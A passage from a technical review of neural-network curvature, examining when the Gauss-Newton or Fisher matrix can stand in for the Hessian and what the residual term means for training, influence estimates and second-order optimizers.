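A few confident mistakes can make C much larger than F, even though C shrinks faster than F as a classifier fits its training data. In the binary case, if p is the probability the model gives an example's correct class, the example's factor is (1 − p)² in C and p(1 − p) in F. The example therefore contributes more to C than to F when p is below 0.5. Suppose p is 0.99 for 90% of examples and 0.01 for the rest, and all the logit gradients have the same length. The average factor is then 0.098 for C and 0.0099 for F.

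Confident mistakes are common on test images but rare on training images that a network has fit. Thomas and colleagues don't say which images they used for the scale and cosine comparison, but they used test images for other measurements on the same runs. If they also did so here, small errors cannot explain the high cosine between H and F. The result would also concern the curvature of the test loss, which can differ from the curvature that affects training.

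The squared Frobenius distance between F and C was measured on training images. The two matrices eventually coincided for some models, but large differences remained in others even at low training losses.

### Replacing H with F in a formula

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether F could replace H in the Takeuchi information criterion, an estimate of the gap between training and test loss:

(1/N) tr(H⁻¹C)

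The criterion multiplies C by the inverse of H, so errors in the small eigenvalues of H could have large effects. For example, if the true eigenvalue in some direction is 0.01 and F gives 0.001, that direction's contribution becomes ten times too large, even though a trace or a cosine would barely change.

The criterion predicted the gap almost equally well with F in place of H. But H has so many eigenvalues near zero that its inverse is unusable, so Thomas and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. The test therefore supports replacing H with F only for eigenvalues within three orders of magnitude of the largest. It excludes the nearly flat directions, where R can be larger than G.

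An even simpler formula, tr(C)/tr(F), worked best when the gap between training and test loss was large but tended to overestimate small gaps. Since tr(F) = tr(H) in most of these networks, the formula's success is not evidence that F and H have similar eigenvectors.

### The few large eigenvalues of a classifier's Hessian

Thomas and colleagues cite *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, for the observation that most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero. A few, called outliers, are much larger than the rest. Papyan attributes the outliers to G, specifically to the part of G that comes from the average gradients of the classes.

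A simplified network shows how classes can produce outliers. Suppose each logit's gradient is the same for every image. With ten classes, every row of J is then one of ten vectors, so JᵀJ has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, however many images there are. G can have ten nonzero eigenvalues under squared error but at most nine under cross-entropy, because A then maps an equal change in every logit to zero.

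If the gradients also depend on the image's true class, there are ten vectors for each of the ten classes, so there can be at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues under squared error and 90 under cross-entropy. In a real network, the gradients vary between images of the same class, which adds many smaller eigenvalues. This could produce about ten outliers, a group of intermediate eigenvalues and a large bulk near zero. Published spectra vary widely, and some have small clusters between the outliers and the bulk.

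In Li and colleagues' ten-class problems, the ten leading eigenvectors of C spanned almost the same subspace as those of H. This supports a link between the gradients and the leading directions of H, but it does not by itself show that the outliers come from G, because C and G are different matrices.

A direct attribution requires measuring G or R separately. By Weyl's inequality, if the tenth-largest eigenvalue of H is 50 and no eigenvalue of R exceeds 10 in absolute value, the tenth-largest eigenvalue of G is between 40 and 60, so G has at least ten eigenvalues of 40 or more. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of G closely matches that of H, but this covers only one of the outliers.

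Both matrices also need to be computed from the same images, because mini-batches exaggerate the extreme eigenvalues, as Granziol and colleagues showed. A small batch can create an apparent outlier. With the four perpendicular gradients, G has four eigenvalues of 2, but computing it from only one example gives one eigenvalue of 8 and the rest zero.

### The small eigenvalues of F

In the CIFAR-10 network of Bauer and colleagues, F had thousands of very small eigenvalues, spread almost evenly over many orders of magnitude. This is compatible with a spectrum of a few outliers and a bulk near zero, because eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 are far apart on a logarithmic scale but all appear to be zero next to an eigenvalue of 100 on a linear scale.

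When eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude, a trace or a cosine also reveals little about the smaller ones. The eigenvalues within a factor of ten of the largest account for about 90% of the trace and 99% of the squared Frobenius norm. The others, which may number in the thousands, account for the remaining 10% and 1%.

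## Training results that depend on the residual term

Many methods that need the inverse of the Hessian use the inverse of G instead, which leaves out the residual term R. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as standard practice in estimating how training examples affect a model. Whether it is harmless depends on how the matrix is used. Leaving R out often helps in optimization, but in some training methods R determines whether test accuracy rises or falls.

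### Gradient penalties with ReLU and GELU

A gradient penalty steers training toward flatter regions by adding the length of the loss gradient, times a strength ρ, to the training loss. Differentiating the penalized loss L + ρ‖∇L‖ brings in the Hessian, so each step becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + ρ H∇L / ‖∇L‖)

Ordinary SGD never computes R, but this update contains R∇L.

Dauphin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, each with ReLU and with GELU. Without the penalty, the ResNet-50 reached a test accuracy of 76.8% with either activation. As the penalty coefficient ρ rose to 0.1, accuracy increased with GELU and decreased with ReLU. They then moved from GELU toward ReLU by raising β in the activation uΦ(βu). Accuracy fell as β grew with ρ fixed at 0.1, but β made no difference without the penalty.

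The problem appears in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs max(0, w − tᵢ), with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, if the loss is the average output. The gradient is the share of thresholds below w, which is about w, so the penalty is about ρw and its slope is about ρ. But the software sets ReLU's second derivative to zero, so it computes a slope of 0 and the penalty has no effect on the update. If we replace ReLU with uΦ(βu) and set β = 10, the computed slope is close to ρ for w near the middle of the range. With β = 100,000, it is about 80ρ at a threshold and almost zero at most other points. It still averages about ρ across the range, but its value at any single point is almost useless as an estimate of the penalty's slope.

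Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoids this problem. It moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original point. In the example, the gradient at w + ρ is about w + ρ, which includes the slope that the software missed. Dauphin and colleagues found that SAM worked with both activations and matched the gradient penalty's results with GELU.

### Changing only the second derivative

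ReLU and GELU also differ in their outputs and slopes, so Dauphin and colleagues isolated the effect of the second derivative by overriding it in the software. Their "augmented ReLU" keeps ReLU's output and slope but uses a bell curve centered at zero as its second derivative. Their "diminished GELU" keeps GELU's output and slope but sets the second derivative to zero everywhere. On ImageNet with the gradient penalty, augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and diminished GELU did about as badly as ReLU.

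At any given weights, these changes affect R but not G, so the experiment is strong evidence that R can change a training result. It tests only the terms in R that contain φ″, because the cross-layer terms with φ′ are present in all four versions. It also doesn't measure how large R is, and Dauphin and colleagues note that R generally does not produce large eigenvalues.

The difference between the activations was even larger in a related experiment. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, to make a ResNet-50 resist small adversarial changes. With this penalty, accuracy on unmodified images was 16.9% with ReLU and 60.3% with GELU. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images and needs no second derivatives, gave about 59% with either activation. The penalty involves derivatives with respect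 to both inputs and parameters, so the result supports the same mechanism but does not test R itself.

### Weight noise and the trace of R

Another way to favor flat regions is to add random noise to the weights during training. If the noise has variance σ² in each weight, the expected loss is approximately

L + ½σ² tr(H)

Christopher Bishop's 1995 analysis, originally about input noise, replaces tr(H) with tr(G) because R is zero at a perfect fit. Dauphin and colleagues tested this replacement by comparing weight noise, a penalty on tr(H) and a penalty on tr(G). Penalizing tr(G) raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the other two methods barely helped.

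Dauphin and colleagues conclude that the residual term R is useful in the update but harmful in the penalty. These claims are compatible because the gradient of tr(G), a penalty that omits R, still contains second derivatives of the network. For the network f = ab under squared error, tr(G) is a² + b², and its gradient (2a, 2b) equals 2∇²f∇f.

This evidence is weaker than that from the activation experiment. In a ReLU network without batch normalization or shared weights, R has zero trace away from the kinks, so the penalties on tr(H) and tr(G) are the same function. Any difference in results would then come from how the software estimates the traces. Batch normalization can make the traces differ in the networks tested, but estimation noise could still explain the results. The team estimated tr(H) as vᵀHv for one random Gaussian vector v. The variance of this estimate is 2‖H‖_F², which depends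 on R even when tr(R) is zero. Using two vectors made no difference, but a second vector only halves the variance. The paper's formula for weight noise also omits a factor of one half, so at the same σ², weight noise penalizes the trace half as strongly as the explicit penalties do.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction, without retraining the network. The estimate is proportional to ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, where m is the prediction and ℓ is the loss on the removed example.

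In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of replacing H with G in this formula. They trained small tanh networks on 1,797 8 × 8-pixel images of handwritten digits and compared the estimates with the results of about 5,000 actual retrainings per setting. They started with H, replaced it with G, and then simplified G in three more steps, ending with K-FAC, a widely used approximation. For eight-layer networks, the table shows how much of the total error, and of the total loss in the quality of the estimates, came from replacing H with G.

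| Training epochs | Share of the matrix error due to dropping R | Share of the lost quality due to dropping R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 5% |

Most of the harm from dropping the residual term R came early in training, although the resulting error in the matrix was small. Dropping R mattered much less later, as the network's errors shrank. These networks were small enough for the team to compute all the eigenvalues of H and discard those below 0.0001 in absolute value.

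In larger models, H can be unusable even if it is the right matrix in theory. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model, an iterative solver using H repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. The influence estimates changed with the number of iterations allowed. Using G avoided this problem, though inverting it was still impractical at that scale.

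### Gauss-Newton steps in language-model pretraining

An optimizer can multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix, called a preconditioner, to take larger steps in flat directions and smaller steps in steep ones. Newton's method uses H and the Gauss-Newton method uses G.

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) applied the full Gauss-Newton method to language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters, without forming the matrix G. At each step they linearized the network and used Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, to minimize the quadratic approximation to the linearized network's loss. They then used a line search to choose how far to move.

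The study compared this Gauss-Newton method with AdamW, Muon and SOAP, a variant of Adam that works in rotated coordinates. With very large batches, the 150-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 Gauss-Newton steps. SOAP needed 292 steps, and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. A version of Gauss-Newton that treated each layer separately took 78 steps, so most of the gain did not require curvature between layers.

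When every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW stayed above 4.4.

The method's lower step count does not mean it uses less computation. In the 54-step run, each batch had 240 million tokens, which Muon processed in pieces of about 131,000, so each Gauss-Newton step took roughly 1,800 inner steps. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a way to find the limits of second-order optimization, and their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

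The experiment shows that an optimizer can do very well without R, but not that including R would have hurt, because the team never ran Newton's method. They also kept the full cross-entropy loss on the linearized network instead of using its quadratic approximation, and this made little difference. That comparison tests the effect of the loss's higher derivatives with respect to the outputs, and both versions leave out R.

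### Why Gauss-Newton can outperform Newton

McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, argue that Gauss-Newton works well for a reason unrelated to approximating the Hessian. Under squared error, gradient flow changes the errors at the rate −Ke/N, so errors along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues shrink slowly. If the parameters instead follow −G⁻¹∇L (with a pseudoinverse where G is singular), the outputs change at the rate

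df/dt = −J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe

The matrix in front of e is a projection onto the output changes that the network can make to first order. If the rows of J are linearly independent, this projection is the identity, and every error shrinks like exp(−t), regardless of the eigenvalues of K. With cross-entropy, the errors p − y shrink at the same rate under the same condition. McKay and colleagues call this error whitening. Newton's method lacks this property because R prevents the factors of J from cancelling.

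The network ab shows the effect in a single step. Start at a = 2 and b = 1, where the output is 2, and take one full step toward a target of 1 or 3:

| Method | Output when the target is 1 | Output when the target is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| Newton | 1.28 | 3.56 |
| Newton, with negative eigenvalues set to zero | 1.22 | 3.56 |

Gauss-Newton gets closer to the target in both cases. Negative curvature cannot fully explain this, because H has no negative eigenvalues when the target is 3.

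Yet only H describes the curvature exactly. Suppose a step d changes the output by Jd + q, where q is the second-order change. The new loss is ½(e + Jd + q)². The quadratic approximation with H includes the product eq but omits (Jd)q, which is third-order in d and hardly matters for a short step. The approximation with G omits both. After a tenth of the Gauss-Newton step toward the target of 1, the approximation with H differs from the true loss by 0.00008 and the one with G by 0.0007. A full Gauss-Newton step makes Jd equal to −e, so eq and (Jd)q cancel. The approximation with G then gives a loss of 0 and the one with H gives 0.08, while the true loss is 0.003, so G is the better preconditioner for a full step.

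As the step d gets shorter, the contributions ½dᵀGd and ½dᵀRd shrink at the same rate, so their ratio does not change. McKay and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that R becomes negligible for small enough steps because the network is then almost linear.

Gauss-Newton can also be much worse than Newton when the network cannot fit its targets. For example, if f = θ² and the target is −1, the best parameter is θ = 0. Starting from θ = 0.1, a Newton step gives θ of about 0.002, while a Gauss-Newton step gives θ = −4.95, because Gauss-Newton omits R, which contributes nearly all of the curvature at that point.

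McKay and colleagues trained small networks with Gauss-Newton, Newton, Adam and Muon. On a regression task whose loss was the fourth power of the error, Gauss-Newton reached a loss orders of magnitude below the others. On a standard problem of solving a differential equation with a network, Newton failed even with twice as many iterations. Their Newton method used a low-rank approximation to H with its negative eigenvalues set to zero, so the results may not apply to other ways of handling negative curvature.

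The team also measured the cosine similarity between the Gauss-Newton and Newton directions on the regression task. The similarity should be close to 1 where the residual term R is negligible.

| Optimizer that produced the weights | Cosine at a loss near 0.01 | Cosine at a loss near 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Muon | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Preconditioning with JᵀJ/N | 0.79 | 0.97 |

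At the same loss, R mattered far more along the path of Newton's method than along the path of the method that used JᵀJ/N, so a low loss alone does not determine how important R is.

### Measurements in language models

Language models cannot predict every token with confidence, so their errors stay large throughout pretraining. This rules out a near-perfect fit as a reason to ignore the residual term R, but R may still be small because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

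The transformer architecture also adds to R. Self-attention averages information across tokens, with weights given by a softmax of query-key products. The layer's output is linear in the value weights, and *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) shows that the corresponding diagonal block of R is zero under squared error. The softmax makes the output nonlinear in the query and key weights, so H and G can have different traces in a transformer even if its only activation function is ReLU.

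Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, compared the spectra of H and G directly. They trained a transformer with 150 million non-embedding parameters on 3 billion tokens, using Adam and batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They used 1,200 matrix-vector products per spectrum, which let them resolve eigenvalues less than a millionth of the largest.

The largest eigenvalues of H and G agreed at every batch size, as they do in image classifiers. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) also finds that they match closely for most of training in a ReLU network under squared error. It proves that, for a network with one hidden layer, the two eigenvalues differ by at most the average of ‖e‖‖x‖, where e is the error and x is the input. This bound requires no second derivatives, unlike the general bound on R.

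In the language model, the small eigenvalues of H and G decayed at different rates. Meterez and colleagues fitted a power law to them, with an exponent of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. With these exponents, the 10 millionth eigenvalue is about 83 times smaller than the 100,000th for G, but only 20 times smaller for H.

The match between H and G at the top of the spectrum also became less reliable after Meterez and colleagues rescaled both matrices to account for Adam's effective step sizes. With batches of 64, the negative eigenvalues of the rescaled H were as large in absolute value as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were much larger. G has no negative eigenvalues, so R must be at least as large as the negative eigenvalues of H. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that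 the cause is hidden units that are almost never active, because Adam divides by a running average of gradient size, which is close to zero for these units. The negative eigenvalues in Cai and colleagues' pretraining runs were comparatively small, so the relative size of R after such rescaling seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) also reports large negative eigenvalues in a much bigger model, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, using short passages from Wikipedia. Under cross-entropy, these eigenvalues can only come from R. The estimate used just ten iterations, too few to reveal the spectrum in detail, and the passages were not necessarily part of the model's training data.

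Meterez and colleagues also tested how long training can proceed without R. From each checkpoint, they continued training on a linearized network, with either the full cross-entropy loss or the quadratic approximation that uses G. They evaluated the resulting weights on the real network. The table gives the share of the training run for which each approximation predicted the drop in loss to within 10%, for batches of 64 and a gradually falling step size. Each test lasted 10% of the run, so the maximum share is 10%.

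| Checkpoint | Linearized network, full cross-entropy | Quadratic approximation with G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.4% |

Both approximations fail early in training and work well near the end. R may contribute to the early failures, but linearizing the network also freezes the Jacobian, which can change a lot over thousands of steps. The two approximations differ only in how they treat the loss, so R does not cause the gap between them at 50% and 70%.

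## What matching largest eigenvalues do and do not show

The overlap plot of Andreyev and Beneventano compares only largest eigenvalues. Concluding from it that the Hessian is the Fisher matrix in image classification takes five premises:

1. Three independent quantities agree, namely the largest eigenvalues of H_B, K_B/b and J_BᵀJ_B/b.
2. J_BᵀJ_B/b is the Fisher matrix.
3. Matrices with equal largest eigenvalues are nearly equal.
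4. If the averages over mini-batches agree, the matrices agree on each batch, and so do their top eigenvectors.
5. Agreement at one stage of training, on small image sets and in networks without batch normalization, carries over to other stages, losses and tasks.

Each premise is false or too broad as it stands, but each has a weaker version that is easier to defend.

### The plot contains only one real comparison

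K_B/b and J_BᵀJ_B/b have the same nonzero eigenvalues in any network, so their agreement is not evidence about training. *ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) uses the same kind of identity to compute the nonzero eigenvalues of G and their eigenvectors exactly from a much smaller matrix.

The comparison with H_B tests the effect of R_B, because R_B could have shifted H_B's top eigenvalue. The match also appeared at a range of batch sizes. How much it rules out depends on how closely the curves agree. If the eigenvalues are near 500 and the smallest difference visible on the plot is 2%, the overlap limits the average shift to about 10. R_B could still have much larger eigenvalues in other directions.

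### The loss determines whether JᵀJ/b is the Fisher matrix

J_BᵀJ_B/b equals the Fisher matrix when the loss is half the squared error, but not when it is cross-entropy. The squared-error result also holds for regression, so it isn't specific to image classification. Under cross-entropy, when a network gives ten classes equal probability, the top eigenvalue of J_BᵀJ_B/b is at least ten times that of the Fisher matrix.

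The obvious fix is to restore the output curvature, and full-batch experiments suggest that this works for the largest eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues of H and G matched closely in their ten-class experiment and in a network they trained with the logistic loss to distinguish airplanes from automobiles.

### Equal largest eigenvalues do not imply a small R

Let u be the top unit eigenvector of G, and w that of H. For any unit vector v, vᵀHv = vᵀGv + vᵀRv. No unit vector has greater curvature than the top eigenvector, so setting v = u gives a lower bound on the top eigenvalue of H, and setting v = w gives an upper bound:

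uᵀRu ≤ λ_max(H) − λ_max(G) ≤ wᵀRw

Both bounds lie between −‖R‖ and ‖R‖, so the top eigenvalues differ by at most ‖R‖. This is Weyl's inequality for the largest eigenvalue.

A small R therefore forces the largest eigenvalues to agree, but we can't choose to make R small. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) points out that the Gauss-Newton approximation has no natural control parameter, so its accuracy depends on how large the errors are.

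The argument from the plot needs the converse, that matching eigenvalues imply a small R, and this is false. Take the network ab at a = 10 and b = 0, with a target of 1. The output is 0 and the error is −1, so the network has not fitted anything yet. The matrices are

G = [[0, 0], [0, 100]], R = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]] and H = [[0, −1], [−1, 100]]

The largest eigenvalues of H and G are 100.01 and 100. H also has an eigenvalue of −0.01, and the corresponding eigenvalue of G is 0. Both matrices have trace 100, and the cosine between them is 0.9999.

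Even so, the two matrices give very different optimization steps. A full Gauss-Newton step (with a pseudoinverse, since G is singular) moves b to 0.1, and the network then outputs exactly 1. A full Newton step moves a to 0 and leaves b at 0. The output is still 0 there and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent from that point would not move.

When R is small compared with the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of G, the top eigenvalue shifts by approximately R's curvature along G's top eigenvector:

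λ_max(H) ≈ λ_max(G) + uᵀRu

In the example, u points along b and R has zeros on its diagonal, so this first-order shift is zero. The second-order correction is

Σⱼ (uⱼᵀRu)² / (λ₁ − λⱼ)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G and the sum runs over its other eigenvectors uⱼ, with eigenvalues λⱼ. Here it is 1²/100 = 0.01, which accounts for the difference. The largest eigenvalue is therefore sensitive to R mainly along a single direction. If G were diag(100, 0) and R were diag(0, −90), the top eigenvalues would match exactly, even though R would be almost as large as G.

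### Evidence that R is small among the leading directions

Measurements in trained classifiers make such extreme cases unlikely near the top of the spectrum. *DOME* (2025) cites four earlier studies that link the Hessian's outliers to G. It also cites Papyan's finding that, with C classes, G has on the order of C² outliers, C of which are much larger than the rest. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) reports that the only previous work to study R systematically found no contribution from R to the outliers.

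In *ViViT*, Dangel and colleagues also compared eigenvectors. With cross-entropy, the C leading eigenvectors of H and G, where C is the number of classes, spanned nearly the same subspace except early in training. This is much better evidence that H and G are similar than matching largest eigenvalues, but with ten classes it covers only ten directions.

*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) gives an argument that could apply to the whole matrix. It splits the Hessian into a positive matrix proportional to the gradient noise covariance and a second term, which is the only possible source of negative eigenvalues. Near a minimum, the negative eigenvalues are tiny compared with the major positive ones. The paper concludes that the second term is probably small too, unless it is extremely asymmetrical.

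The same reasoning fails for G and R in the network ab. At a = 10 and b = 0, R has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but H's negative eigenvalue is only −0.01. R couples a flat direction to a very steep one, and G's curvature in the steep direction nearly cancels R's negative curvature. Small negative eigenvalues in H therefore do not prove that R is small.

R can also be fairly large and do little harm if it acts in directions where G is much larger. Rhee and Byun give an example with the network output x² + ay² and a ridge penalty. For a = 1/64, the largest absolute eigenvalue of R is four times the ridge weight, but the Gauss-Newton curvature differs from the true curvature by at most 1/16 of its own value in every direction. Whether G can safely replace H therefore depends on the direction in which R acts as well as on its size.

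### Batch averages can conceal differences

Averaging hid most of the difference between H_B and G_B in the earlier example of the network ab with targets of 1 and 3. To first order, the top eigenvalue of H_B exceeds that of G_B by u_BᵀR_Bu_B, where u_B is the top eigenvector of G_B. This shift changes sign when the errors do. It is 0.8 for one target and −0.8 for the other, so averaging cancels it and leaves little more than the second-order correction, which is 0.07 for both targets.

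If R_B is small for every batch, Weyl's inequality guarantees that the largest eigenvalues of H_B and the kernel agree closely on each batch. R_B is plausibly small late in training, when a network fits nearly every example, but the plotted averages do not test this. Andreyev and Beneventano already show the largest eigenvalue of H_B for individual batches in other figures, so a batch-by-batch comparison would need only the kernel's largest eigenvalue for the same batches.

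The eigenvectors need a separate test. Since Gu = λ_max(G)u, it follows that Hu − λ_max(G)u = Ru. If Ru is small, u is nearly an eigenvector of H. More exactly, the angle θ between u and H's top eigenvector w satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖Ru‖ / (λ_max(G) − λ₂(H))

provided that λ₂(H), the second-largest eigenvalue of H, is below λ_max(G). At a = 10 and b = 0, the bound is about 0.01, so the two eigenvectors are about half a degree apart.

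If the two largest eigenvalues are close together, a tiny R can rotate the top eigenvector by a large angle. Suppose G is diag(4.001, 3.999) and R has zeros on its diagonal and 0.01 in its other entries. Adding R to G raises the top eigenvalue by only 0.2% but turns the top eigenvector by 42 degrees. Such near-ties can occur in small batches, because the eigenvalues of K_B/b are all equal when the examples' gradients are perpendicular and equally long.

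Andreyev and Beneventano remark that, in practice, the top eigenvectors of different mini-batch Hessians point in completely different directions. The average top eigenvalue across batches therefore combines curvatures along many directions and is not the curvature of the full loss along any one of them.

### Other stages, networks and tasks

The largest eigenvalues of H and G also match outside the setting of the overlap plot, in the cross-entropy experiments of Cohen and colleagues and in the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied.

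The evidence about the rest of the matrix is less favorable:

- Thomas and colleagues found that H and F were not aligned at the start of training.
- Hong and colleagues found that R shrank relative to H as their digit classifiers trained, but was relatively larger in deeper networks.
- Granziol and colleagues cite a study by Ghorbani and colleagues in which a significant part of the Hessian spectrum was still negative at the end of training on ImageNet.

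The ImageNet result is direct evidence that R is nonzero late in training, on a far larger dataset than the one in the overlap experiment.

Batch normalization adds another difficulty. Cohen and colleagues found that with batch normalization and squared error, the sharpness was sometimes very high at initialization and dropped steeply as soon as training began. In some batch-normalized networks trained with very small step sizes, the sharpness settled below 2/η at the points gradient descent visited, but just above 2/η between them. Comparing H and G only at the visited points would miss the curvature that mattered for stability.

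Small-batch training with cross-entropy would be particularly useful to examine. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues with a batch size of 8, the sharpness fell during most of training. Sharpness usually falls late in training because predictions become confident, but this decline began when training accuracy was only 66%, so they doubt that it had the same cause. Measuring G as well as the sharpness would show whether the decline came from G or from R.

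### What the overlap supports

In the experiment's setting, the overlap supports using the top eigenvalue of K_B/b to track the average top curvature of the mini-batch losses. This is useful because computing K_B takes only first derivatives, and the matrix is small when the batch is small. The method of Dangel and colleagues avoids storing the whole Jacobian by processing one layer at a time, and takes roughly as much computation as C gradients.

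The advantage disappears for large batches, where power iteration on the Hessian is usually more practical.

The overlap also suggests that R_B contributes little to the largest eigenvalue on average, which supports using blocks of K to explain high mini-batch curvature. It does not justify replacing H with F in a method that inverts the matrix or in a gradient penalty, where Dauphin and colleagues found that R can determine whether test accuracy rises or falls.

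### Measurements that would test more

Several better tests need only the products Hv and Gv for chosen vectors v, so they don't require storing a full matrix. Subtracting Gv from Hv gives Rv.

- **R along the top eigenvector.** For each batch, R_Bu_B gives both the first-order shift in the top eigenvalue and a limit on how far the top eigenvector can turn. Using the mini-batch gradient instead of u_B would test whether G_B can replace H_B in Batch Sharpness.
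- **Angles between leading subspaces.** If the columns of U and W are the k leading eigenvectors of G and H, the singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. Li and colleagues used these angles to compare H with C. On two-class synthetic data, they compared five-dimensional subspaces and found that the first two cosines were close to 1.
- **Negative eigenvalues.** These put a lower limit on ‖R‖ if the measurement uses the full training set. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend measuring negative curvature separately from the "GN-Gap", their measure of the relative difference between the Hessian and its Gauss-Newton part for a pair of layers. Their measure uses derivatives with respect to activations, but a version for parameters would suit plain ReLU networks, where R acts only between layers.
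- **Traces.** Comparing tr(H) with tr(G) cannot reveal R in plain ReLU networks, but the trace of R² can, because it is zero only if R is zero. It equals the average of ‖Rv‖² over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At a = 10 and b = 0 in the network ab, tr(R) is 0 but tr(R²) is 2.
- **The same plot under cross-entropy.** This would compare H_B with both the output-weighted kernel and the unweighted K_B, each divided by b. If G_B accounts for the top curvature, the largest eigenvalue of H_B should follow that of the output-weighted kernel and fall away from that of K_B/b as predictions become confident.

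Shuffling the training labels while keeping the weights fixed would help explain why the largest eigenvalues match. G_B does not depend on the labels under either standard loss, so any change in the top eigenvalue of H_B would come from R_B. If the eigenvalues still matched after shuffling made the errors large, small errors could not be the reason they match. If they no longer matched, the original match depended on how well the network fitted its labels.
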